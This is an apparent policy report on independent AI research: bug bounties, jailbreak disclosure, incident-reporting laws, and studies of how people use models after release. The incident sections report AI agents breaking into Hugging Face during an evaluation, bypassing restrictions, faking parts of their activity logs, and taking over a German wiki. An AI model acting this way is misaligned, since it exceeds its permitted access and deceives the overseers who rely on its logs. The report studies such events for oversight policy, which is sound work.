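OpenAI responded first, extending its legal safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. By July 2024, it promised protection in its bug bounty terms for "model issues research" that followed its policy. But in February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

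Developers have since expanded their bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, but the public ones mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March that covers, for example, hidden instructions on a web page that hijack a user's agent, but not jailbreaks. The terms of Anthropic's public bounty, dated May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks, though the company accepts reports of them by email. Anthropic's safe harbour protects research "in accordance with this Policy", so it is unclear whether it covers somebody who tests the model's refusals. Anthropic alone still decides who has acted in good faith.

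OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks in private programmes. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, against its biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 and free access to a model for testing. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prevents them from describing a jailbreak without the company's permission, even after it has been fixed. These programmes can improve the safeguards, but regulators and customers learn little from them about how often the safeguards fail. Regulators could ask companies to report each year how many jailbreaks were found, how severe they were and how long each took to fix.

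In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. It covers good-faith testing for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A company that adopts it exempts such research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue. The statement excludes people who demand payment for their findings or copy a model to build a competitor. It contains no explicit promise about account suspensions and no independent judge of good faith. In the May record of Anthropic's bounty terms, the field for this safe harbour was blank.

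The EU Code of Practice goes further but covers fewer researchers. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models, and not to retaliate legally or technically if the evaluators follow rules much like those of the 2024 proposal. A signatory can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. The code comes closer to the full proposal than any other government-backed scheme, but it is voluntary, and signatories set the criteria for access. A student who tests the cyber model from an ordinary account may have no protection under it.

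American law has changed less. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this wording does not necessarily apply to all AI research. For instance, a researcher who gets a model to produce racist answers may not have found a security flaw.

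In 2024 the head of the US Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against exempting AI research from section 1201. She reasoned that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the copyright provision, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers can use this reasoning in their defence, since it implies that some common techniques do not violate section 1201. Other techniques might still violate it. The next set of exemptions will not begin until October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, and even an exemption for AI research would not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account.

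### From report to publication

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, argues that researchers need both protection and somewhere to send their findings. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. The proposals are based on coordinated disclosure in software security, where the person who finds a flaw and the company agree to keep it secret until there is a fix.

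OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days. It then validates the flaw, works on a fix while both sides keep the details confidential, and agrees on a publication date with the researcher. It may also give the flaw a number in the public CVE list, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This process excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour, which go through separate channels.

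The same steps would work for a jailbreak of the invented cyber model.

1. The researcher records the model version, how they reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product), the prompts, and how many attempts succeeded. They stop once they have shown that the flaw exists.
2. They send this to the developer, say whether anyone has already used the flaw to cause harm, and give a planned publication date.
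3. The developer acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and rates its severity.
4. The developer repairs the model or filter, and the researcher tries the jailbreak again, with small variations. A filter that blocks only the reported wording hasn't fixed much.
5. After the fix, or after 90 days if there is none, the researcher publishes the flaw, the affected versions and the developer's response, without a working attack if that would still be dangerous.

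A disclosure deadline gives the developer a reason to act on a reported flaw. In its bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it confirms in writing that they may disclose it, but sets no date when this confidentiality must end. A regulator should ask for such a date, with an extension if a neutral coordinator agrees that publication would cause serious harm.

### Flaws shared by several models

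A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a developer that publishes its own fix may expose its competitors' customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to report a shared flaw separately to each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work this can be. The 12 reporting systems it compared had forms with seven to 53 fields and defined flaws differently. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

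The proposed remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that requires six answers and produces one report for many recipients. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and those answers determine the remaining questions. The form also asks about child sexual abuse material and directs those cases to the proper authorities, because sending such material as evidence can be a crime. The researcher can then send the report to chosen developers, security agencies and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a complementary system in which organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about a particular Llama model.

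Longpre and Zhu's team designed the form with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also leaves recipients to decide when to publish a report if one developer needs a week to fix the flaw and another needs three months. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates software disclosures, could set a common date. If one affected model has public weights, its developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded, and waiting longer will mostly help the developers of closed models.

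### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

A safe harbour lets researchers test a model but doesn't give them the developer's data, such as how many people tried to misuse a cyber model in a given month. The EU has given researchers a right to this kind of data from social media and other large online services.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a researcher applies for access to a platform's data through a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The data must be necessary for studying systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. If the coordinator in the country where the platform is established approves the application, it orders the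 platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Its request must suggest an alternative.

The detailed rules for these requests took effect only on 29 October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Platforms have resisted a separate, older duty to give researchers access to public data, such as posts anyone can view. Their resistance suggests that a legal right to access also needs a regulator willing to enforce it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

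The law covers only platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. It can cover an AI feature inside a designated platform, such as Grok on X. A separate chatbot fits the definitions less well, although its search function may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold. The law probably would not cover a cyber model sold to businesses through a programming interface. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information, but it does not give independent researchers the same power.

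A legislature extending the approach to AI could keep the application process and the independent decision, but it would need stricter privacy rules because people tell chatbots things they would never post publicly. For many questions, researchers could run their analysis on the developer's servers and take away only totals.

### What models with public weights can show

Researchers can avoid most of these obstacles by studying a model whose weights are public. They can run it on their own machines, where nobody can suspend their account or change the model halfway through a study. They can retrain it and examine its internals, and others can repeat the work on an identical copy years later. The licence may still impose conditions. Llama 2's, for instance, ended a user's rights if they sued anyone on the grounds that the model or its outputs infringed their intellectual property.

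Such research can reveal a good deal about closed models, since some attacks developed on public weights also work on them. But it cannot show whether the cyber model's filter stops those attacks, how quickly its developer notices an attacker, or what customers do with the model, because the filter, monitoring and customer records exist only in the company's own service. Regulators who relied on public-weight models alone would know less about the most widely used services than about the models that are easiest to study.

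## Reporting incidents after release

Suppose the hypothetical cyber model has been on sale for two months when a hospital loses access to its patient records for a day. The hospital's technicians suspect that the intruder used an AI agent. A researcher may already have warned the developer about the weakness involved, but the regulator also needs to know that somebody has exploited it and what damage followed. An incident is an event in or around a model's use that causes harm or nearly does (a near miss). Incident reporting rules determine which incidents must be reported, to whom and how quickly.

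### What happens to a report

The hospital and the developer may each know only part of what happened. The regulator should take reports from both, because it may never hear about this incident if only the developer can report. California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services does this through a confidential portal open to developers and members of the public, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

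The first report should be short, because the people who know most are busy stopping the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that where a full report would interfere with the response, the law could require a simple notice and leave the details until the developer has dealt with the incident.

Then somebody has to investigate. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would apply to the hospital too:

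- What instructions did the model have, and which safeguards were on?
- How did the developer detect the incident, and how long did that take?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- How soon did the developer warn the people affected?
- Is any of the harm continuing?

A regulator needs the legal power to ask such questions, since it can't know which details matter until after the event.

If the intruder's method would work elsewhere, the regulator should warn other hospitals the same day and publish an account of the incident later. It should also review its decision to allow the model's release. If the regulator allowed the release because the model had failed to break into a practice network, it now has a reason to retest the model and perhaps tighten the conditions of release.

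### The duties in 2026

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Voluntary, for developers that sign | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
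| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours |
| Recipient | EU AI Office | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another authority for imminent threats | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | No routine publication | No routine publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Nothing before the duty starts |

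The AI Act column covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 73 of the act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, have a separate duty to report incidents to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains. The 2024 text gave them up to 15 days to report most incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for this duty. But in July the EU amended the act, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards for high-risk systems as one of the reasons. Providers using the draft guidance should therefore check its dates against the amended act.

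New York also amended its law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments signed on 27 March brought the Act closer to California's law and gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. They kept the shorter deadline of 72 hours, which the law firm's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* presents as one of the remaining differences between the two laws. In practice, a developer with users in both states will have to meet New York's deadline, since an incident that qualifies in one state will normally qualify in the other.

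Few official figures on incident reports are available for 2026. California's first summary is due in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed one serious incident report, but it has not published a total.

### A break-in below California's threshold

SB 53 had its first real test in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened:

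- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. That kind covers a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The behaviour counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

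Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was debatable whether the incident met each of these conditions. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide it. The evaluation was meant to draw out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The last condition was the hardest to meet because the damage was limited and far short of mass casualties. Mission Local has since reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception.

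California's officials still concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Mission Local adds that the law also did not cover the unauthorised access that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

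A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair aim, since the state would learn nothing about frontier models from a report of a stolen laptop. But these incidents concerned what the models themselves could do. Under the definition, developers must also establish deception and increased risk before they report, even though the state needs the report to judge both.

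OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not yet law. The announcement mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If that count is right, the state learned of this kind of incident mostly from companies' voluntary statements and the press.

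### A report that may not have been required

In Europe, OpenAI reported an incident that arguably fell below the reporting threshold. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and the Commission confirmed in September that it had received a serious incident report about the takeover. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds that the takeover fits none of the categories in the legal definition well, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. The amended act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still contains this definition.

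Hennis suggests that the Code of Practice made filing a report easier because its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these reasons mattered, but a regulator can easily copy the Code's wording.

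The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they said anything in public. Without knowing when the Commission received the report, outsiders can't judge whether the company met a deadline of "without undue delay". Even if they knew, they would have to argue about how much delay is undue, so the code's deadlines in days are easier to enforce.

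### How broad the definition should be

If the law defines incidents narrowly, officials get few reports and can investigate each one properly, and developers know what they have to report. But a law triggered only by deaths or huge losses mostly produces reports of events that are already widely known. Arnold and Llerena propose asking instead for the information most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures.

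Whether a broad definition would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports, as critics usually object, depends on how long the reports are. If 5,000 short reports arrive in a year and each takes 20 minutes to read, the reading takes about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. Investigating an incident takes far longer, so the regulator needs a rule for choosing which reports to follow up. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), counts this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

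Near misses are worth including because they happen more often than disasters and usually earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses would have given an official a reason to ask about it at the time. The AI Act does not mention near misses, but Hennis points out that the Code of Practice mentions them three times. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether to update their safety framework or a model's risk report, but they do not have to report them to the AI Office.

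However, companies that look harder find more near misses. A developer that monitors every agent may record 200 near misses in a quarter while a careless competitor records five. If the regulator publishes those numbers as a ranking, the first developer has a reason to look less. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that no company suffers for finding a problem.

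A regulator can have both breadth and speed if it asks for less detail about less serious events. For the cyber model, the duties could be:

- **Within 24 hours:** a phone call about any attack that threatens lives and may still be going on.
- **Within 72 hours:** a one-page notice if someone steals the weights, if the model enters a computer system without permission, or if a real attacker gets past the filter, whether or not any harm followed.
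- **Within 60 days of a notice:** a full report on causes and repairs, if the regulator asks for one.
- **Every quarter:** the number of near misses of each type, with a description of any new type.

### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

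The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report, in their own words, what went wrong. Analysts read the reports and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and add the account to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert whoever can fix it, such as the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

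The analysts find most signals by reading the reports. If three crews who have never met describe misreading the same chart, the chart is probably confusing, and the analysts don't need to know how many other crews read it correctly. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

People who report incidents have two protections. Their reports go to NASA, which runs the system and cannot punish anyone. NASA does not pass on names except when a report involves an accident or a crime. The FAA promises to waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. A pilot who has made an honest mistake is therefore better off reporting it.

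An AI regulator could copy most of this for individuals. An engineer at the cyber model's developer could report to a body that cannot fine the company and would keep the engineer's name secret. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Waiving penalties for companies is more questionable, because a developer could rush out a model, report each failure promptly and avoid every penalty. The regulator could limit the waiver to near misses the company did not intend, and withdraw it if the same fault recurred. Anonymity would also be weaker than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report was about.

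### Confidential or public reports

California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The governor and legislature receive a yearly account without names. Developers will probably write more frankly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't request the reports. The exemption also keeps details in some reports that would help attackers from being released through these requests.

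When incident reports are kept secret, a hospital cannot protect itself against problems it does not know about. An incident from January 2026 may not appear in California's summary until a year later, and then only as part of a total. Secrecy also shields the regulator from scrutiny, since nobody can see whether it acted on the reports it received. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face break-in, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies worked through the published facts and asked many of the questions that officials would need to ask.

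Confidentiality rules can also keep an agency from passing on the reports it receives. A state emergency office may be unable to judge a threat to national security, yet Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing what companies report about internal use of their models. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it.

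A reasonable compromise is to keep reporters' names and attack methods confidential but publish a short entry for each serious incident within, say, 30 days. The entry would name the model and describe the type of event, the harm and the progress of the fix. If the developer needs longer to fix the flaw, the regulator could postpone the entry and publish the reason for the delay afterwards.

### Databases built from news and volunteers

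Anyone can look up incidents in public databases, which existed before any of these laws. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find and group news articles about harm from AI. People submit published reports to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, and editors check them. These databases cover every kind of AI and many countries, and no developer can keep an incident out of them by interpreting a definition narrowly.

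Incident databases built from news reports depend on what journalists notice. Model failures inside a company, near misses and harms that victims keep private seldom appear. The takeover of the German wiki happened in the spring but reached the press only in September, so such a database could not have listed it for months. A famous company attracts more coverage than an obscure one with the same fault, and incidents in countries with few technology reporters may go unrecorded. The number of entries may also rise just because the press is covering AI more.

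The databases are more useful for checking an official system than for replacing it. The Commission wants its reports to be compatible with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework. Officials could then use shared categories and dates to match incidents across the two lists, and ask developers about those that appear only in the news.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a regulator has received 40 incident reports about model A, which has 10 million users, and 30 about model B, which has 1 million users.

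| | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 30 | A |
| Reports per million users | 4 | 30 | B |
| Share of incidents reported | 1% | 50% | |
| Estimated incidents | 4,000 | 60 | A |
| Estimated incidents per million users | 400 | 60 | A |

An official who looked only at the number of reports would investigate A. Dividing reports by the number of users makes B look more than seven times as bad as A. But if people report only 1% of A's incidents and 50% of B's, A's true incident rate per user is nearly seven times B's.

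The share of incidents that get reported could easily differ that much between the two models. Model B might be sold to hospitals, whose staff have a duty to report incidents and someone to report them to. Model A might be a free consumer app whose users blame themselves when something goes wrong and have never heard of the regulator.

The regulator can rank the models without knowing the exact reporting shares. A is worse whenever its reporting share is less than about 13% of B's (4 divided by 30). For example, if people report half of B's incidents, A is worse when they report fewer than about one in 15 of A's.

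One way to estimate the shares is to find a second list of incidents that does not depend on the first. Suppose insurers' files contain 200 incidents involving A, of which two are also among the regulator's 40 reports. That suggests a reporting share of 1%. If the files contain 20 incidents involving B, and ten are among the 30 reports, B's share is about 50%. These figures are rough because there are so few matches. A's share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, and B's from 27% to 73%. At the least favourable ends of both ranges, the two models are about equal. The method also assumes that an incident in the insurers' files is no more likely than any other to reach the regulator. But serious incidents tend to appear on both lists, so the method will usually overstate the share of incidents reported.

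The number of users may also be the wrong denominator. If A's users ask one question a week while B's users run agents all day, B will look worse on a rate per million users than on a rate per million tasks.

When drug regulators know neither how much a drug is used nor what share of incidents is reported, they can compare the mix of reports. Suppose 12 of model A's 40 reports (30%) concern leaked passwords, compared with 50 of 1,000 (5%) for all other models. A's share is six times as high. A common screen for drugs flags ratios of at least two that are based on at least three cases and unlikely to be due to chance, so the regulator should investigate whether A leaks passwords. If people under-report all of A's problems equally, the ratio stays the same. But a news story about leaked passwords could prompt more reports of them and raise the ratio even if the model hadn't changed.

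### Signs that a reporting system is failing

A low number of reports may mean that little is going wrong, that the definition is too narrow, or that developers are not complying. The regulator can distinguish between these by taking 20 incidents from the news and checking each one against the rules. If most fall outside the definition, as the summer's break-ins did in California, the definition needs changing. If most qualify but were never reported, the regulator has an enforcement problem. It is also worth contacting a developer that files nothing while its competitors file regularly. The number of reports should rise when a new reporting system starts to work, and the regulator should tell ministers this in advance, or they may mistake the rise for an increase in accidents.

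The categories can be too vague to be useful. SB 53 asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the model's version, which safeguards were on, or how the developer discovered the incident. Two developers could describe the same fault differently, and an official might not notice the match. A simple check is to have two staff members separately sort the same 50 reports into the categories. If they often disagree, or put a third of the reports under "other", the yearly totals for each category will mean very little.

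The hardest failure to see from outside is a report that nobody follows up. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident system did not prompt it and had received no report that the law required. A regulator should record when it answered each report, what it asked, what the developer repaired and whether any rule changed as a result. An auditor can then pick ten closed cases and ask the developers to show that the repairs still work. People who report incidents also need to hear the outcome. The hospital's technicians will probably not fill in a second form if they never learn what happened to the first.

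## Measuring use and effects after release

People file incident reports when they notice a harm and suspect that a model caused it, as the hospital's technicians did. When a bank uses the hypothetical cyber model to repair a flaw before an attacker finds it, nobody files a report. A regulator who reads only incident reports therefore learns about the model's harms but almost nothing about its benefits.

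Incident reports also miss slow harm. If programmers who rely on a model gradually lose the ability to spot flaws themselves, there is no single event to report. Harm can also be spread so thinly that no victim complains. If a model wastes ten minutes for each of a million users, they lose about 167,000 hours in total, but each user has little reason to report a ten-minute loss.

A regulator has to know how people ordinarily use a model after release and what changes as a result. Developers hold most of the records of use. Measuring the effects usually takes a survey, an audit or a trial.

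### Counting uses without showing conversations

Outsiders who read chatbot conversations would learn about users' illnesses, debts and business plans. Anthropic addresses this with a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), in which a model reads the conversations and people see only grouped totals. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups (a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR) used the tool to run their own studies.

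Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what task the user was working on. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff then reviewed the questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the next steps.

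1. Anthropic drew a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations for each group, from a fixed period in April and May 2026. It sampled only individual users' accounts and left out business plans and companies that reach the model through the programming interface.
2. Claude read each conversation and answered the questions.
3. The software tallied the multiple-choice answers. It sorted the free-text answers into clusters of similar ones, and Claude wrote a short description of each cluster.
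4. The software dropped clusters with too few conversations or accounts, or merged them with others.
5. Anthropic's staff read every remaining description. They looked for privacy problems, misleading wording and details of how users had got around safeguards, and edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study. They also threw out all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude.
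6. The researchers received the descriptions and totals, but never the conversations. They had about 60 days to analyse them, and Anthropic later published the same data.

The Stanford lab found that in over half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older models do.

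Anthropic could review the write-ups only for privacy, confidential information, details that would help people misuse the model, and accuracy. It could not block an unwelcome finding. But it chose three groups it already knew and trusted, so the pilot doesn't show how the company would treat a critic.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers phrase their questions. If they ask what Claude did wrong without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault in every conversation. Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems and that a second run on the same data would produce different clusters. It advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to explore what each category contains.

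When Anthropic first checked the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. That check covered only conversation topics, not the judgements about mood and behaviour that the Oxford lab relied on for its preliminary finding that people were more positive when Claude was warm.

### What the Economic Index measures

Anthropic uses the same kind of analysis for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work and elsewhere. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used data from 5 to 12 February, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) gives the sample as one million conversations. For the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of from a single week. The main text doesn't give the total number sampled.

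Daily sampling shows patterns that a one-week sample would miss. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. Those who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. Their reports of learning bear on the worry that programmers will lose their skills but can't settle it, because, as Anthropic points out, people's skills can erode even while they report learning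 more.

Only 12% of the survey's respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. The whole index also covers only one company. If students moved to a competitor's chatbot, coursework would decline in Anthropic's figures even if students' overall use of AI hadn't changed.

Anthropic also chose the categories to study the economy, so a session in which somebody writes attack code might count as a script produced for work. Frequency can also be a poor guide to importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis was the most common use, but scientists who answered a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

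Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, has a more basic complaint about company figures: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a project Reuel co-leads, which collects and analyses real conversations on a public platform. The August pilot partly addresses her complaint because outsiders chose the questions. But Anthropic still drew the samples and ran the tool, so a regulator that wanted independent corroboration would need the right to watch the sampling or repeat it.

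### Uses too rare for a sample

Suppose one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to attack a power grid. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 37% chance of containing no such attempt (0.999999 to the power of one million). With 250,000 conversations, as in the August pilot, that chance rises to 78%. A sample needs about three million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

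Even then, the attempt would not appear in the published totals, because the software drops or merges small clusters. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would reveal only uses that occur in at least about one in 5,000 conversations. The real minimums may differ, but any minimum large enough to protect the privacy of someone with a rare illness would also hide crimes that are just as rare.

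The developer could instead search all its conversations for one specific danger. Suppose it has 100 million conversations a month, 100 of which are dangerous, and a filter that catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The filter would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read over 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, which is expensive and a serious intrusion. A second, stricter filter can reduce that number, but it would miss more of the dangerous conversations. Usage samples are good for studying common behaviour, but searching for rare and dangerous behaviour requires a narrow target and its own privacy rules.

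### What misuse reports count

Developers also publish figures on the misuse they detect, such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts. A count like this can rise because more people are misusing the model, because the developer is better at catching them, or because it is banning more people by mistake.

A regulator can find out whether a rise in bans reflects more misuse or better detection by testing how many attackers the developer catches. Suppose testers open 100 accounts on the cyber model and imitate known attackers, and the developer, which doesn't know which accounts are theirs, catches 40. If it also correctly banned 2,000 real accounts for attacks that month, about 5,000 accounts were probably attacking. If it correctly bans 3,000 the next month and catches 60 of 100 test accounts, the estimate is still 5,000, so estimated misuse has not grown even though bans rose by half.

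The estimate assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers. The most skilled are probably harder to catch, so the true number is likely higher. The regulator should also ask how many bans the developer reversed on appeal, which gives a rough idea of how many were mistakes.

Misuse figures are a poor measure of damage because developers often can't tell whether a banned user achieved nothing or had already broken into several companies.

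### A survey and a trial

A developer can see that someone chats with a model every night, but learning whether that person has friends requires asking them. Gallup, a polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, while *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) gives the exact figure as 15,925.

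A third of the respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers say they cannot determine why from their findings. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI friendship may change people's social lives, or something else may explain both the loneliness and the AI use. A teenager who has just moved to a new town, for instance, might be lonely and also have more time for a chatbot.

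In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used non-random online samples, so participants may differ from the rest of the population. The social media company Pinterest supported the study through its Impact Fund, which is a reason to want the full questionnaire and data, though not evidence of a fault.

Surveys on the same subject can also differ in what they count. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) finds that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. This figure isn't comparable with Gallup's 33% because the ages, the countries and the definition of companionship all differ. A regulator that wants to track a trend has to ask the same kind of sample the same question every year.

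Surveying the same people twice would help separate cause from effect. If people who started using an AI friend in January were already lonelier in December than those who didn't, the loneliness came first. But a third factor, such as a move to a new town, could still explain both.

A randomised trial deals with that problem. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers and colleagues, reports the results of one in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women having breast scans to one of two groups. In one group, radiologists read the scans with the help of AI. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without it. Women at higher risk were about equally likely to be in either group, so a difference in results must come from the way radiologists read the scans, or from luck.

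| | Gallup's survey | The mammography trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | About 106,000 women in Sweden |
| Who decided on the use of AI | The participants | Chance |
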